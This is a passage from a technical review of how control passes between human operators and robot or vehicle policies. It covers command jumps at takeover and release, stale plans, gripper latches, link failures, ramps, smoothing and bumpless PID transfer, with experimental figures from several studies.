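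In each run, the operator got a stable grasp on an object by remote control, then let the policy run and took over three times. The researchers did ten runs with each method on each of two tasks, which gave 30 takeovers per method per task. One task used an electric drill and the other a bread clip, the small plastic tag that closes a bag. Two operators took part. The command jump was the size of the change in the hand's joint commands from the control step just before a takeover to the one just after.

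They compared four ways of turning the operator's fingers into commands for the robot's:

- Direct switching copies the operator's posture from the moment of takeover.
- The simple offset converts the operator's posture into robot joint angles as usual, then applies only the change in those angles since takeover. This is the anchored formula given above.
- A Jacobian method works from the operator's fingertip movements and uses the hand's geometry to calculate how much each joint must turn to reproduce them.
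- The researchers' own method, relative retargeting, is also anchored at the takeover, but it searches at every step for the whole hand posture that best reproduces the operator's fingertip movements.

On the bread clip, direct switching produced a mean jump of 0.0438. The simple offset reduced it to 0.00623, a cut of 86%, and relative retargeting reduced it to 0.000068, a cut of 99.8%. These figures have no stated unit, so they are best read as ratios. On the drill, direct switching produced a smaller jump, 0.0275, because the robot's hand and the operator's were both closer to a fist. Relative retargeting reduced it to 0.000265, a cut of 99.0%, and the Jacobian method did about as well on the drill.

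In principle, the simple offset should also produce no jump. The remaining 0.006 could arise because the operator's fingers moved slightly between readings, or because the robot's posture at takeover did not exactly match the policy's last command.

Direct switching caused the dropped tools and released triggers mentioned earlier. With relative retargeting, the robot kept a stable grasp in nearly every trial, and the one failure, on the bread clip, was caused by something the operator did after the takeover. The test favoured anchoring in one respect, because the robot's fingers were holding an object and barely moving, so a mapping that starts from the current posture had little motion to disturb. Taking over in the middle of a fast finger movement would be harder. The measurements also cover only the hands, not the arms.

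### The price of starting from a mismatch

Anchoring hides the difference between the operator's posture and the robot's, but the difference lasts until the takeover ends. If the operator's thumb and finger are 3 centimetres apart at takeover and the robot's are 5 centimetres apart, the operator can close theirs completely and the robot's will still be 2 centimetres apart. The operator then has to release control, reopen their hand and take over again.

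Relative retargeting deals with this in its search, which mainly matches the movements of the fingertips relative to the wrist while the operator's hand is open. As the operator's thumb and a finger approach each other, the search gives more weight to the distance between the robot's fingertips and shrinks the target distance, so that the robot's pinch closes when the operator's does. Other terms penalise large changes between steps and parts of the hand coming too close to each other.

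The researchers tested how well people could work with each method once they had control. Operators started with control, so the jump did not affect the results. Two operators each ran five trials with each method on each task.

| Method | Placing small parts: mean time | Grasp retries in ten trials | Picking up the drill: mean time | Trigger pressed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 52.9 s | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
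| Simple offset | 56.7 s | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Jacobian | 68.0 s | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| Relative retargeting | 42.8 s | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

The simple offset removes most of the jump but was slightly worse than direct copying on every measure, and the Jacobian method was worse still. Both methods convert small movements into small joint changes without checking the shape of the resulting grasp. In fast movements, the errors accumulated until the fingers were misaligned or touching each other. Relative retargeting gave the fastest times and needed only one retry.

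Direct copying had one advantage, in that the drill's trigger worked in all ten trials, compared with eight for relative retargeting. With relative retargeting, a given bend of the operator's finger does not always produce the same bend of the robot's, and operators could not feel when the trigger had moved. Some needed a moment to adapt. The samples are small, and most of the time saved on the small parts came from one of the two operators, whose time fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds, while the other's fell from 43.9 to 40.0.

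### Matching and sharing

*Hand-in-the-Loop* describes its method as a blend of human and autonomous control. In full takeover the operator's authority dominates, while in copilot mode the policy keeps control and the operator adds small corrections. But the finger retargeting does not depend on sharing authority. Its formula uses the robot's posture at takeover and the operator's movement since then, and has no term for the policy's later commands. The jump at takeover is small because the two starting points match, and it would be just as small with α at 0.

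For the arms, the software instead adds a small displacement to the policy's target. It estimates the speed of the operator's wrist from readings 0.04 seconds apart, smooths the estimate and converts it into the displacement. When the wrist is still, the displacement is zero and the policy's target is unchanged. In simplified form, the executed command is a + h, where a is the policy's target and h is the displacement, so the command jumps by h when a human input appears.

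This additive rule handles a light touch well, since a push of 0.001 changes the command by 0.001. Unlike the common formula, it never reduces the policy's share. If the policy is moving the arm right at full speed, an operator who wants to reverse it has to command a leftward speed greater than the policy's rightward speed. With equal limits on both commands, the operator can only stop the arm. Full takeover exists for such cases, and the researchers intended it for substantial recoveries.

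They also compared the two modes as sources of training data. Starting from a policy trained on 20 hours of remote-control demonstrations, they added one hour of new data, recorded either as further demonstrations or during interventions. They tested each resulting policy ten times on each of three long tasks, such as taking an assembly apart with an electric drill. Policies trained on interventions outperformed those trained on more demonstrations by 19% on average, and the copilot data generally gave the best results. The researchers attribute this to the copilot data staying closer to what the policy would have done on its own. Because the scores reflect every difference between the kinds of data, the smaller jump may explain little of the gain.

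### Bringing the operator and the robot together

An anchored mapping redefines the operator's pose so that the disagreement is zero. Other designs keep the mapping unchanged and physically bring the two poses together before transferring control.

One way to make it easier for a person to step in is to put motors in the operator's device. Operators often steer a robot arm by moving a smaller copy of it, called a leader arm. *RoboCopilot* (2025) points out that with earlier devices, the leader and the robot drift out of step while the policy is running, which makes it hard for a person to take over. A leader with motors can follow the robot during autonomous operation, so that its pose matches the robot's when the person takes hold of it. *HACTS* (2025) does this by synchronising the joints of the leader and the robot in both directions. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*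 (2026) extends the approach to leaders and robots with different joints. Its software calculates where the robot's hand is, finds the joint angles that would put the leader's hand in the same place, and continuously drives the leader there.

Ai and colleagues add touch sensors to the grips of two motorised leader arms, whose parts cost about $1,257 in total. The leaders track the policy's joint targets, and the operator takes over by touching a grip. If a takeover began only when the operator moved the leader, the operator would first have to push it away from the matching pose, and the handover would start with a mismatch between the leader and the policy's targets. Triggering on touch starts the handover before the leader has moved out of that pose. The motors then stop holding the leader's position and only support its weight, so the operator can move it freely. A touch hands over both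 arms, the torso, the wheeled base and the grippers together, which prevents the policy from driving the base while the person corrects an arm. The experiments compare training methods, so they do not isolate how much the matching contributes.

A motorised leader keeps the operator's pose matched to the robot's throughout the takeover, which avoids the offset that an anchored mapping leaves. It requires a device that can push the operator's hand into place, though, and an ordinary motion-tracking glove has no motors, so many glove systems use anchoring instead. In *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the operator holds a cube with printed markers that a camera tracks, and a key press records the cube's pose and the robot's as anchors. Control still switches entirely from the policy to the operator. The anchor covers only the arm. A neural network converts the glove's finger posture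 directly into joint angles for the robot's hand, so a mismatch in the fingers can still cause a jump.

Lin and colleagues combine anchoring with a check. While the robot holds its last command, the software compares that command with the pose the operator's hands would produce and transfers control only when the arm and finger differences are both within fixed tolerances. The anchor then absorbs any remaining difference. Since the anchor alone would prevent the jump, the check probably helps mainly by limiting the offset the operator has to work with afterwards.

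A robot standing at a table can usually wait while a person takes control, but a moving car cannot. *ROVE* (2026) shows how long this can take with a humanoid. A supervisor pauses the policy when a failure looks likely. A second person, in a headset and motion-capture equipment, sees what the robot sees and copies the pose of its body and hands as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control over, and a filter limits abrupt changes in the joints. Even skilled operators began with hesitant movements, pulled the hand back, or spent a while adjusting to the robot's posture. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and marks its end separately in the data.

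The hesitation measurably affected training. *ROVE* learns to score how promising each moment of a recording is, and it puts a penalty at the end of the adaptation stage so that the awkward movements count as part of the failure. With the penalty at the start of the takeover instead, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials out of twenty. On both tasks, though, HG-DAgger, which treats everything the person does during a takeover as correct, produced a policy that often moved hesitantly and did worse than the one trained without any corrections.

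## When the human input disappears

The hand has now reached a point in line with the cup, and the person lets go of the joystick. The software has less information at this release than at a takeover, when it receives a command that it can compare with the policy's. Here it receives a zero, or nothing at all, so the designer has to decide in advance what the machine should do.

### What a missing input can mean

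A person who lets the joystick return to its centre may be happy with where the robot arm is going, may want it to stop, or may need a moment to judge how far away the cup is. If they are steering from another room, the connection may have dropped. The joystick signal alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

In SAPS, Zhou and colleagues treat zero input as "go on" and return full control to the policy at the next step. The convention is older than VLAs. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had a robot estimate how likely each object on a table was to be the person's goal, and add its own movement to the person's 50 times a second. Without input, the estimates stay the same and the hand keeps moving, making progress towards each object in proportion to its probability. At every step, the planner assumes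 that the person is about to stop steering and the robot will finish the task, which makes the calculation much faster. Close to a likely target, the robot reduces its help so that the person can adjust the final grip.

Other designs, such as Oh and colleagues' matrix method and the joystick that sets the speed of the robot's hand, treat zero input as a command to stop. That makes stopping easy, but the person has to keep pushing nearly all the way to the cup.

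Having the autonomous controller continue when the input stops doesn't suit someone who only wants to pause and think. Under SAPS's Takeover rule, they can hold the arm almost still by keeping the stick slightly off centre, because a deflection of 0.01 takes full control and moves the hand at 1% of its top speed. Under Blending, they have to cancel the autonomous command with an equal and opposite input.

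Brain interfaces pose the problem differently because the user's commands arrive only now and then. The mobile robot in *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024) keeps the user's last command in force until the next one arrives, and blends it with an autonomous command weighted by the system's confidence about the destination. If the last command was a left turn and no new one arrives, the human part of the blended command remains a left turn.

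A decoder that has to choose between "left hand" and "right hand" will still pick one when the user is imagining neither. *Entropy-based Motion Intention Identification for Brain-Computer Interface* (2019) calls this state intentional non-control and argues that the robot should then carry on unchanged, for example by holding an artificial arm in position. It proposes detecting the state from the entropy, or irregularity, of the brain signal, so that the software recognises "no command" directly instead of inferring it from a weak command.

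The strictest convention is the dead-man's rule, familiar from trains and powered lawnmowers. The machine runs only while the operator holds down a pedal, handle or bar, and it stops when they let go. This separates being present from giving a command, so an operator who centres the stick but keeps hold of the grip is treated as pausing rather than gone. The rule requires a continuous grip, which the man with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' home trial might not be able to provide. The designer also has to choose a safe way of stopping, because an arm sags when it loses motor torque and a car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane is in danger.

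Ai and colleagues similarly distinguish the operator's presence from their commands, but for a different purpose. An operator who holds one of the touch-sensitive grips on the leader arms without moving it stays in control, and the robot's arms stay still. Control returns to the policy only when the operator lets go.

### Letting go of a spring-centred stick

When a person lets go of a joystick, its spring moves it through every position between a full push and zero, and the software registers a release only when the reading falls below the activity threshold. Suppose the policy and the person both command full speed towards the cup, which is a speed of 1. The table shows the speed that the arm receives as the stick returns, under the three SAPS rules and under the proportional rule from the previous section, in which the person's share equals the size of the push.

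| Stick reading | Takeover | Blending | Cosine | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 (released) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Takeover, the arm slows almost to a stop and then receives the full autonomous command in a single step. Zhou and colleagues' real arm jumped from nearly zero to 75 centimetres a second within 67 milliseconds. Blending keeps α at 0.5 while the human command shrinks to nothing, so the arm slows to half speed, which the person did not intend and the policy did not command, and then jumps to full speed.

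Agreement between the human and the policy prevents a command jump at a takeover, but not at a release. The human command has almost reached zero before the software reacts, so the command jumps by roughly the policy's whole command, whatever the person was doing a moment earlier. Each slow release of a spring-centred stick therefore ends with the reverse of the jump caused by the accidental brush in the previous section.

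Cosine avoids the jump in this example because it compares only directions, and the two commands point the same way until the end. After a push at right angles to the policy's motion it would jump by 0.5, and after an opposing push by almost 1. It should therefore be gentler at releases than at takeovers, as long as the correction has brought the policy's commands into line with the person's. The proportional rule has no jump, but the arm still loses a quarter of its speed halfway through, when the person's half-strength push replaces half of the policy's motion.

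The size of the jump also depends on how fast the stick returns to zero. If it snaps back within one control step, the software receives no intermediate readings, and under Takeover the arm in this example continues at full speed. If it takes three steps, the last reading before zero is one third and the jump is 0.67. If the person eases off over a whole second, or 15 steps, the jump is 0.93. After a disagreement, a slower release reduces the jump instead. If the person had been pushing at full speed away from the cup, a snap release would reverse the arm from −1 to 1 in one step, a jump of 2, while a slow release would bring it nearly to rest first and halve the jump.

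As at a takeover, a higher threshold leaves most of the jump in place. At a threshold of 0.2, the jump is 0.8 under Takeover and 0.4 under Blending. A higher threshold does protect against a worn stick that settles at 0.02 when nobody is touching it. With SAPS's threshold of 0.001, such a stick would count as a permanent takeover, and the policy would never regain control. Ai and colleagues' two-armed robot ignores the first 20% of its joysticks' movement.

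### Plans made before the correction

After the release, the policy resumes from wherever the person's correction left the system. When the person pushed left, the policy still had several actions left in its chunk, all computed from a picture taken before the correction. If the software runs those actions after the release, they will not match the current situation.

The effect of a stale (outdated) plan depends on the kind of command it contains. Suppose the person moved the hand 10 centimetres to the left, and four actions remain in a plan that runs at 15 steps a second. If each action is a shift of 2 centimetres to the right, the hand moves 8 centimetres back towards the glass in about a quarter of a second. If each action is a target position, the next target lies on the old path, 10 centimetres to the right of the hand, and the arm would have to move at 1.5 metres a second to reach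 it in one step.

A policy can keep making new plans while the person is in control, which limits how old the latest plan can be when the person lets go. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the software queries the policy on the same fixed schedule during a takeover as at other times, mainly to record, for training, what the policy would have done. The latest plan can still be almost one full interval old at release. At Zhou and colleagues' rate of one plan every eight steps, a person pushing at full speed could move the hand up to 40 centimetres in that time.

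The obvious remedy is to discard the old plan. *RESETTLE* (2026) does this after an automatic correction, with no person involved. The software clears the pending actions, carries out one recovery action and gives the policy a fresh observation before it moves again.

Ai and colleagues built a longer release sequence for people, and its details differ between their two real robots. One is a Franka, a single arm fixed at a table. The other is an R1 Pro, which has two arms and a torso on a wheeled base.

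| | Franka | R1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Human control continues after the last touch for | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Old plans | Discarded at takeover and again at release | Policy replans from the corrected state before it moves the robot |
| While waiting for the first new plan | The arm holds its position | The human command stays in force for the release step |
| Actions executed from each plan | 8 (0.27 s) | 15 (0.5 s) |

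The release delay deals with brief losses of contact. If an operator shifts their fingers on the grip in the middle of a correction and touches it again within the delay, the policy does not take over. SAPS has no such delay for the hand's motion, so if the person's stick passes through the centre for a single step, the policy can move the real arm by up to 5 centimetres. However, a release delay slows every deliberate release, and the robot has to wait for the new plan as well.

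The operator's device needs the same care as the robot, because the leader arm could jerk in the operator's hand if its motors switched directly from supporting its weight to following the policy again. On the Franka set-up, the software first sets the leader's target to its current position, then switches the motors back to following. The two-second ramp on the R1 Pro applies only to takeovers.

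Ai and colleagues raised their robots' average success rate from 25.6% to 93.9% by training the policies on corrections. They did not compare release sequences, so the figure is little indication of how much the delay or the discarded plans contributed.

Simulation evidence suggests that stale plans may not often decide whether a task succeeds. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten robot policies on chains of household-style tasks under various disturbances, including a push on the arm. Each policy received the same push either at the start of an instruction or in mid-motion, with its queue of planned actions intact. The push lowered success by 4.2 percentage points on average, but a push in mid-motion had no detectably different effect from one at the start (−0.3 points, 95% interval −3.4 to +2.8).

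One reason may be that these policies execute only 1 to 20 queued actions before they take a new observation, so an old plan soon runs out. But a correction lasting several seconds usually moves the arm much further than a push does. Success rates also do not reflect a lunge that spills a drink but still ends at the right place. Old plans can sometimes be better than new ones. When the change affected only the camera images, for example through sensor noise, one policy did better with plans it had made from the clean images than with new plans.

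### A fresh plan towards the wrong object

Replanning gives the policy the hand's current position, but not the person's reason for moving it. If the policy was heading for the glass because it had mistaken the glass for the cup, a new plan may lead straight back there. Many corrections amount to a change of goal, and *CALVIN-MAX* provides limited evidence about these. Of the kinds of change that Pakdamansavoji tested, only a revised instruction did more harm in mid-motion than at the start, by 9.4 points in a small exploratory set. Under the SAPS rules, the person can only push again. When the policy is confidently wrong, Zhou and colleagues rely on the person to keep overriding it.

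In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), the software, not the operator, decides when to return control to the policy. While the operator steers a pair of robot arms, the policy keeps generating actions without executing them. The software compares these actions and the current camera images with a memory of successful runs, and returns control only if both match closely enough on two consecutive checks. The software searches the entire memory during these checks because the operator may have completed part of the task. When the policy is in control, the software searches only around the current stage.

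Tang and Zhi also set separate thresholds for the two directions, using successful demonstrations held out of training. Each threshold for handing control to the operator would reject about 5% of the moments in those demonstrations, and each threshold for handing it back would reject about 30%. The policy therefore has to resemble a past success considerably more closely to regain control than to keep it.

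They tested this by having the robot open the lid of a box that they had moved 5 centimetres so that the first grasp would fail. In all ten runs, the software handed control to the operator and returned it at the right times. Without the check on the proposed actions, the share of correct returns fell from 1.00 to 0.56, since the scene could look right again before the policy was ready to act correctly. LazyDAgger, an older method that uses the difference between the policy's actions and the operator's, never returned control correctly because that difference stayed large throughout the recovery. The test was small, but the result makes sense, since most takeovers begin with a disagreement.

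### Keeping hold of the cup

A gripper is a special case because it is usually either open or closed, and a blend of the two is not useful. Suppose a person closes the gripper on a cup and lets go of the controls, but the policy has not detected that the hand has reached the cup and is still commanding "open". If the policy regained control of the gripper at once, it would open the fingers and drop the cup.

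Zhou and colleagues prevent this with a latch, which keeps the person's last gripper setting in force after the release. On the real arm it lasts five seconds. In simulation it lasts until the policy has changed its own gripper command twice. Waiting for two changes makes sense in the example, because the policy's first change, from "open" to "closed", only matches what the person already did. The second, from "closed" to "open", is a new command to let go, presumably because the cup has arrived.

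The five-second latch is simpler but cruder. The policy makes about nine new plans in that time, each from pictures that show the cup in the gripper, so by the end it will usually be keeping the gripper closed itself. If it isn't, the cup falls when the latch ends. The latch can also stop the policy from correctly letting go early, which leaves the robot holding an object over the place where it belongs. Zhou and colleagues intended the latch to reduce accidental drops but did not test it separately.

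SAPS also fails to count a press of the gripper button as human input. Its activity test uses only the six numbers that move the hand, so if a person presses the button without moving the stick, the policy continues to move the hand while the fingers close.

### When the connection fails

When a person steers a robot over a network, a missing command may not reflect what they want. The software can often tell a centred stick from a bad connection if the operator's device sends a message at every step, including a zero command when the stick is centred. A gap in the messages then means a bad connection.

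In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) built a system that uses such evidence to choose between a remote operator and a VLA running on the robot. It measures command delay, the variation in that delay and the share of commands lost, and it scores camera images for signs of progress or trouble. A small neural network combines these with the joint positions and the current controller to predict when a human expert would switch. The system switches between the two controllers without blending their commands. Because the software runs on the robot, it can still choose a controller when the link is down.

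If the operator is in control and no new command arrives for 500 milliseconds, the robot treats the last command as stale and holds its last target position. This works because the commands are positions. With velocity commands, a robot that kept following an old command of 30 centimetres a second would travel 15 centimetres in those 500 milliseconds.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues changed the quality of the link every eight seconds, from nearly perfect to so poor that no commands arrived. A small robot arm had to put oranges on a plate in simulation and toy ducks on a plate in reality. They ran ten trials of each method per setting.

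| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Mean time of successful trials, simulation | Mean time of successful trials, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 90% | 100% | 15.3 s | 28.3 s |
| VLA only | 60% | 50% | 33.4 s | 59.5 s |
| TEAR | 90% | 90% | 45.2 s | 63.7 s |

TEAR needed the operator for only 19.8% of the control steps in simulation and 27.4% on the real arm, and it succeeded far more often than the VLA alone. But the operator alone did at least as well and finished in less than half the time, even though the robot held its position whenever the commands stopped. Waiting does little harm when the ducks lie still on a table. It would do more harm with a moving object or a link that stayed down for minutes, so a local policy would help most in those cases.

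The transfer to the VLA was also easier to recognise than the transfer back to the human. In recordings of human experts on the real arm, all three measures of link quality got worse before the expert gave control to the VLA. Before the expert took control back, none of the visual signs changed significantly. In a separate offline test, the network found two of seven expert switches. During the real trials, a supervisor had to switch by hand four times, in two of the ten runs.

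*Prompt2Auto* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot continue the operator's motion when the signal stops. An operator first draws a figure, such as a treble clef, by steering a robot arm remotely. From this one example, the software learns to predict the next point of the line from the recent ones. It measures positions relative to the drawing's starting point, so it can recognise the same figure at a different place, size or angle. The operator then starts to draw the figure again next to the first one, and the researchers cut the connection. The software detects the failure, estimates the new drawing's scale by comparing it with the example, and predicts the rest one point at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. It stops when it is near the end of the figure and its uncertainty has passed a set limit.

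This plan cannot become outdated the way an action chunk can, because it starts where the operator left off. But it relies on the strong assumption that the operator wanted to finish the figure they had begun. The researchers describe the drawing task as a simplified form of remote surgery, where a surgeon may stop because something unexpected has appeared. The software also works without a network failure. The operator drags the arm through the first part of a letter and lets go, and the robot identifies the letter from its stored examples and completes it. If the first part is too short to tell two letters apart, Yang and colleagues suggest asking the operator for more. They demonstrated both versions on a real arm but reported no success rates or measurements of the handover.

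A sensor can also fail, and the software may then treat this as the operator letting go. On Ai and colleagues' robots, a touch sensor counts as not touched if it has disconnected or has sent no data for half a second, and this starts the usual release sequence unless another control is in use. If the data stopped while an operator was guiding the arm, the policy would take over after about 0.8 seconds on the R1 Pro and one second on the Franka, and the motors would begin to move the leader while the operator was still holding it.

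## Ramps and bumpless transfer for a single handover

The previous two sections measured how far the command moves at a handover. How much of that movement reaches the cup, the table or the passenger depends on the machine. Designers have two main ways to reduce it. They can spread the change over time, or prepare the incoming controller so that the command changes little at the handover.

### When a jump becomes a jolt

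With velocity commands, the problem is acceleration. Suppose the policy is moving the hand right at its full speed of 75 centimetres a second when the person takes over with a full push forward. The two commands differ by 1.41 times full speed, or 1.06 metres a second. Making that change within one step of a loop running at 20 steps a second would require an acceleration of 21 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity.

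The same jump in commanded speed requires a larger acceleration when the control loop runs faster. The robot maker Franka's software for its arms takes a new command every millisecond and calculates acceleration from the difference between successive speeds, so a change of 1.06 metres per second in one millisecond counts as 1,060 metres per second squared. Franka's *Robot and interface specifications* list a limit of 9 metres per second squared for the hand of one current arm, along with a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A command that exceeds either limit aborts the motion.

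The same software includes a rate limiter, on by default, that trims commands to fit the limits. At 9 metres per second squared, the hand would take at least 0.12 seconds to make the change. Franka intends the limiter for gaps caused by lost network packets, not for handover jumps. It warns that limiting or filtering a command that is not already smooth can make the arm unstable, and recommends switching off both the limiter and the filter when testing a new control loop.

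When an arm is touching something, a jump in the commanded position during a handover can create a dangerous force. Many arms behave like a spring stretched between the commanded and actual positions, so the force on an obstacle is the stiffness times the distance between the two. Franka's example code uses a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. If the hand is resting on a table and a handover moves the command 1 centimetre below the surface, the hand presses 20 newtons harder, roughly the weight of 2 kilograms. A 5-centimetre step adds 100 newtons. Reducing the stiffness to 200 newtons per metre cuts both forces to a tenth, but a 5-newton load then pushes the hand 25 millimetres off target instead of 2.5.

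Starting a takeover from the hand's measured position can also remove a force that the task needs, just as it loosens a robot finger's grip. At the higher stiffness, an arm pressing on a surface with 10 newtons has a commanded position 5 millimetres below the surface. Starting from the measured position removes that gap and therefore the force. *FAWAM* (2026), which trains policies for such tasks, keeps the command continuous at a takeover by having the operator's leader arm follow the policy's command, not the robot's actual position, during autonomous operation.

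A robot with lowered stiffness can still pull against the operator. In *ReDex* (2026), an operator corrects individual fingers of a robot hand by pushing on them. Lower stiffness lets a finger yield, but its motor still pulls towards the policy's moving target. The system therefore lowers the corrected finger's stiffness and also makes its target follow its measured position, while the other fingers keep following the policy at normal stiffness.

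In a simulator test for *A cascade steering shared controller with dual-level dynamic authority* (2020), Marcano, Díaz and colleagues made the steering wheel stiffer around the controller's target angle, so that the driver needed more effort to override it. The wheel then oscillated when the driver let go. To fix this, they increased the damping with the square root of the total stiffness, which made it 2.8 times as strong at the stiffest setting.

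A heavy vehicle filters out much of a jump in engine power. In the cruise-control model in *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), suddenly opening the throttle by a tenth of its range accelerates the car by only 0.13 metres per second squared, so after two seconds it is going about 1 kilometre an hour faster. The vehicle filters jumps in steering and braking less, because the tyres change the force on the car within a fraction of a second.

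### Spreading the change over time

The simplest way to soften a takeover is a ramp, in which α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over T seconds. If neither command changes in the meantime, the executed command changes at each step by

disagreement × length of one step ÷ T

A 2-second ramp at 20 steps a second spreads a disagreement of 1.41 over 40 steps of about 0.035 each. The table applies this ramp to the same takeover, with the policy moving right at 75 centimetres a second and the person pushing forward.

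| Ramp | Change per step (full speed = 1) | Acceleration | Further travel to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 21 m/s² | almost none |
| 0.2 s | 0.35 | 5.3 m/s² | 7.5 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.14 | 2.1 m/s² | 19 cm |
| 2 s | 0.035 | 0.53 m/s² | 75 cm |

The drawback of a ramp, shown in the last column, is that the hand keeps moving to the right. The average value of α during the ramp is 0.5, so the hand travels as far to the right as if the policy had kept full control for half the ramp. Doubling the length of the ramp halves the acceleration and doubles this unwanted travel. With a 2-second ramp, the hand would hit a glass 10 centimetres to its right after about 0.14 seconds, when the person's share was only 7%.

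During a 2-second ramp, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres before the driver has full control. Because a ramp is a short blend, halfway through it the car follows an equal average of the driver's plan and the automation's, which may be worse than either. The ramp also changes how the car responds while the driver is steering, so a driver who turns the wheel further to make up for a weak response may have turned it too far by the time the ramp ends.

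A ramp does less harm when the two commands start close together. On the two-armed R1 Pro robot, Ai and colleagues use a 2-second linear ramp at takeover, which is 60 steps of their control loop. The motorised leader arms have been tracking the policy's targets, so the two commands for the robot's arms usually differ little. The wheeled base has no leader device, and the operator sets its speed with a joystick. If the base is rolling towards a cabinet at 0.3 metres a second and the operator takes over with the stick centred, a 2-second ramp lets it roll another 30 centimetres. On their single-arm Franka set-up, control passes to the operator at once.

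Ramps work better when a person releases control than when they take over. When the person lets go of a spring-centred stick, their command drops to zero, so no unwanted command lingers while the ramp accelerates the robot's hand from rest to the policy's speed. Over half a second, this takes an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, compared with 15 if the hand reached that speed in a single step at 20 steps a second. However, the arm falls behind its plan. If the policy commands small shifts in chunks of eight, a half-second ramp delivers a little under half of the first chunk's movement, and the next plan has to make up the rest.

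### Smoothing and adaptive transitions

Another common method, exponential smoothing, moves α a fixed fraction of the way towards its target at every step:

new α = s × old α + (1 − s) × target α

Smith and colleagues' rule uses s = 0.5, so half of the jump still happens in the first step. Matching the 0.035 first step of the 2-second ramp requires s = 0.975, but α is then still 0.36 after 2 seconds and takes about 6 seconds to fall to 0.05. The exponential curve also does worse when both methods allow the same unwanted travel, because it is steepest at the start and its peak acceleration is twice that of the straight ramp. It is more convenient, however, because the software needs no timer, and if the person lets go halfway through, α turns back towards 1 from its current value.

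Marcano and colleagues tested smoothing in their steering simulator. One driver overtook another vehicle three times with each of four arrangements, moving out of the lane and back at 36 kilometres an hour.

The driver had to work hardest when the steering controller was active throughout, but the ride was the most comfortable. An on/off rule, which switched the controller off when the driver's torque on the wheel passed 4 newton-metres, reduced the effort but produced the largest peaks in sideways acceleration and steering-wheel speed. Smoothing with a time constant of 2 seconds made the return to the lane more comfortable but did not reduce the peaks when the driver first moved out.

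The way α acted on the controller may explain that failure. The controller used α to set the penalty on steering torque in an optimisation, rather than to multiply the torque, and this penalty rose exponentially as α fell. Half a second into the smoothed takeover, α was still about 0.78, but the penalty had grown sixfold. A slow change in α can produce a fast change in the command if the relation between them is steep.

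The best compromise between effort and comfort came from a rule that combined the car's distance from the lane centre, whether it was moving away or returning, and whether the driver was applying torque. The test used only one driver, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about drivers in general.

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compared six ways of changing authority during a takeover. α sets how heavily the car's controller and the driver's each weigh errors in following the planned path, and their torques add at the steering wheel. The paper defines α as the driver's share, so the table reverses its values.

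| Transition | α at the start | α halfway | α just before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S-shaped | near 1 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| Exponential (with a rate of 3) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The adaptive rule sets α, the car's share of authority, to 0.5 plus an amount that grows with the car's distance from the planned path and its heading error, up to a maximum of 1. The car therefore keeps more authority when the driver follows the path less closely. Time affects α only through the fixed start and end of the transition. Because α is never below 0.5 during the transition, the driver has at most half the authority until the end, when α drops to 0 in one step.

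To test the rules, Shehmar and colleagues recorded ten drivers following a set path in a driving simulator, fitted a mathematical model to each, and used the models to simulate the takeovers. In a lane change at 120 kilometres an hour, the transition lasted 5 seconds and the car travelled 167 metres. The error score combined distance from the path, heading, sideslip and the driver's steering. The step had the highest score. In a double lane change, the cooperative rule scored 10.64% lower, and the researchers report a further reduction of 14.44% for the adaptive rule. For one driver's model, the range of steering input in the single lane change shrank from between −2.0 and 1.9 to between −0.9 and 0.9.

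These results partly follow from the set-up. The planned path was always right, so a rule that kept the car's controller involved for longer was bound to follow it better. If a driver leaves the path on purpose, for example to avoid debris the car has not detected, the adaptive rule treats the swerve as an error and gives the car more authority. The modelled drivers also could not be surprised or distracted. A later section covers simulator trials with live drivers, which test the effects of surprise and distraction directly.

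### A controller's hidden memory

Factory engineers faced the release problem long before learned policies existed. A valve often has an automatic controller and a manual mode in which an operator sets the opening directly. When the valve returns to automatic, the controller may command a different opening from the one the operator set. *Implementation*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control*, uses the term "bumpless transfer" for making the two outputs match at the moment of switching.

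The two controllers' commands can differ at the handover because many controllers have memory. A proportional-integral controller, for example, adds two terms. The proportional term is a multiple of the present error, the gap between the target and the measurement. The integral term accumulates past error, which lets the controller remove a small persistent gap that the proportional term alone would leave.

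Suppose the proportional gain is 2, the integral gain is 1 and the error stays at 0.5 while an operator holds a valve at 3. The proportional term is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The integral term, if it starts at 0, grows by 0.5 a second even though the controller is disconnected, and reaches 5 after 10 seconds. If the controller takes over then, its output is 1 + 5 = 6, and the valve jumps from 3 to 6. After a minute, the output would be 31. If the software sets the integral term to 2 just before the switch, the output is 1 + 2 = 3, and the valve stays where it was.

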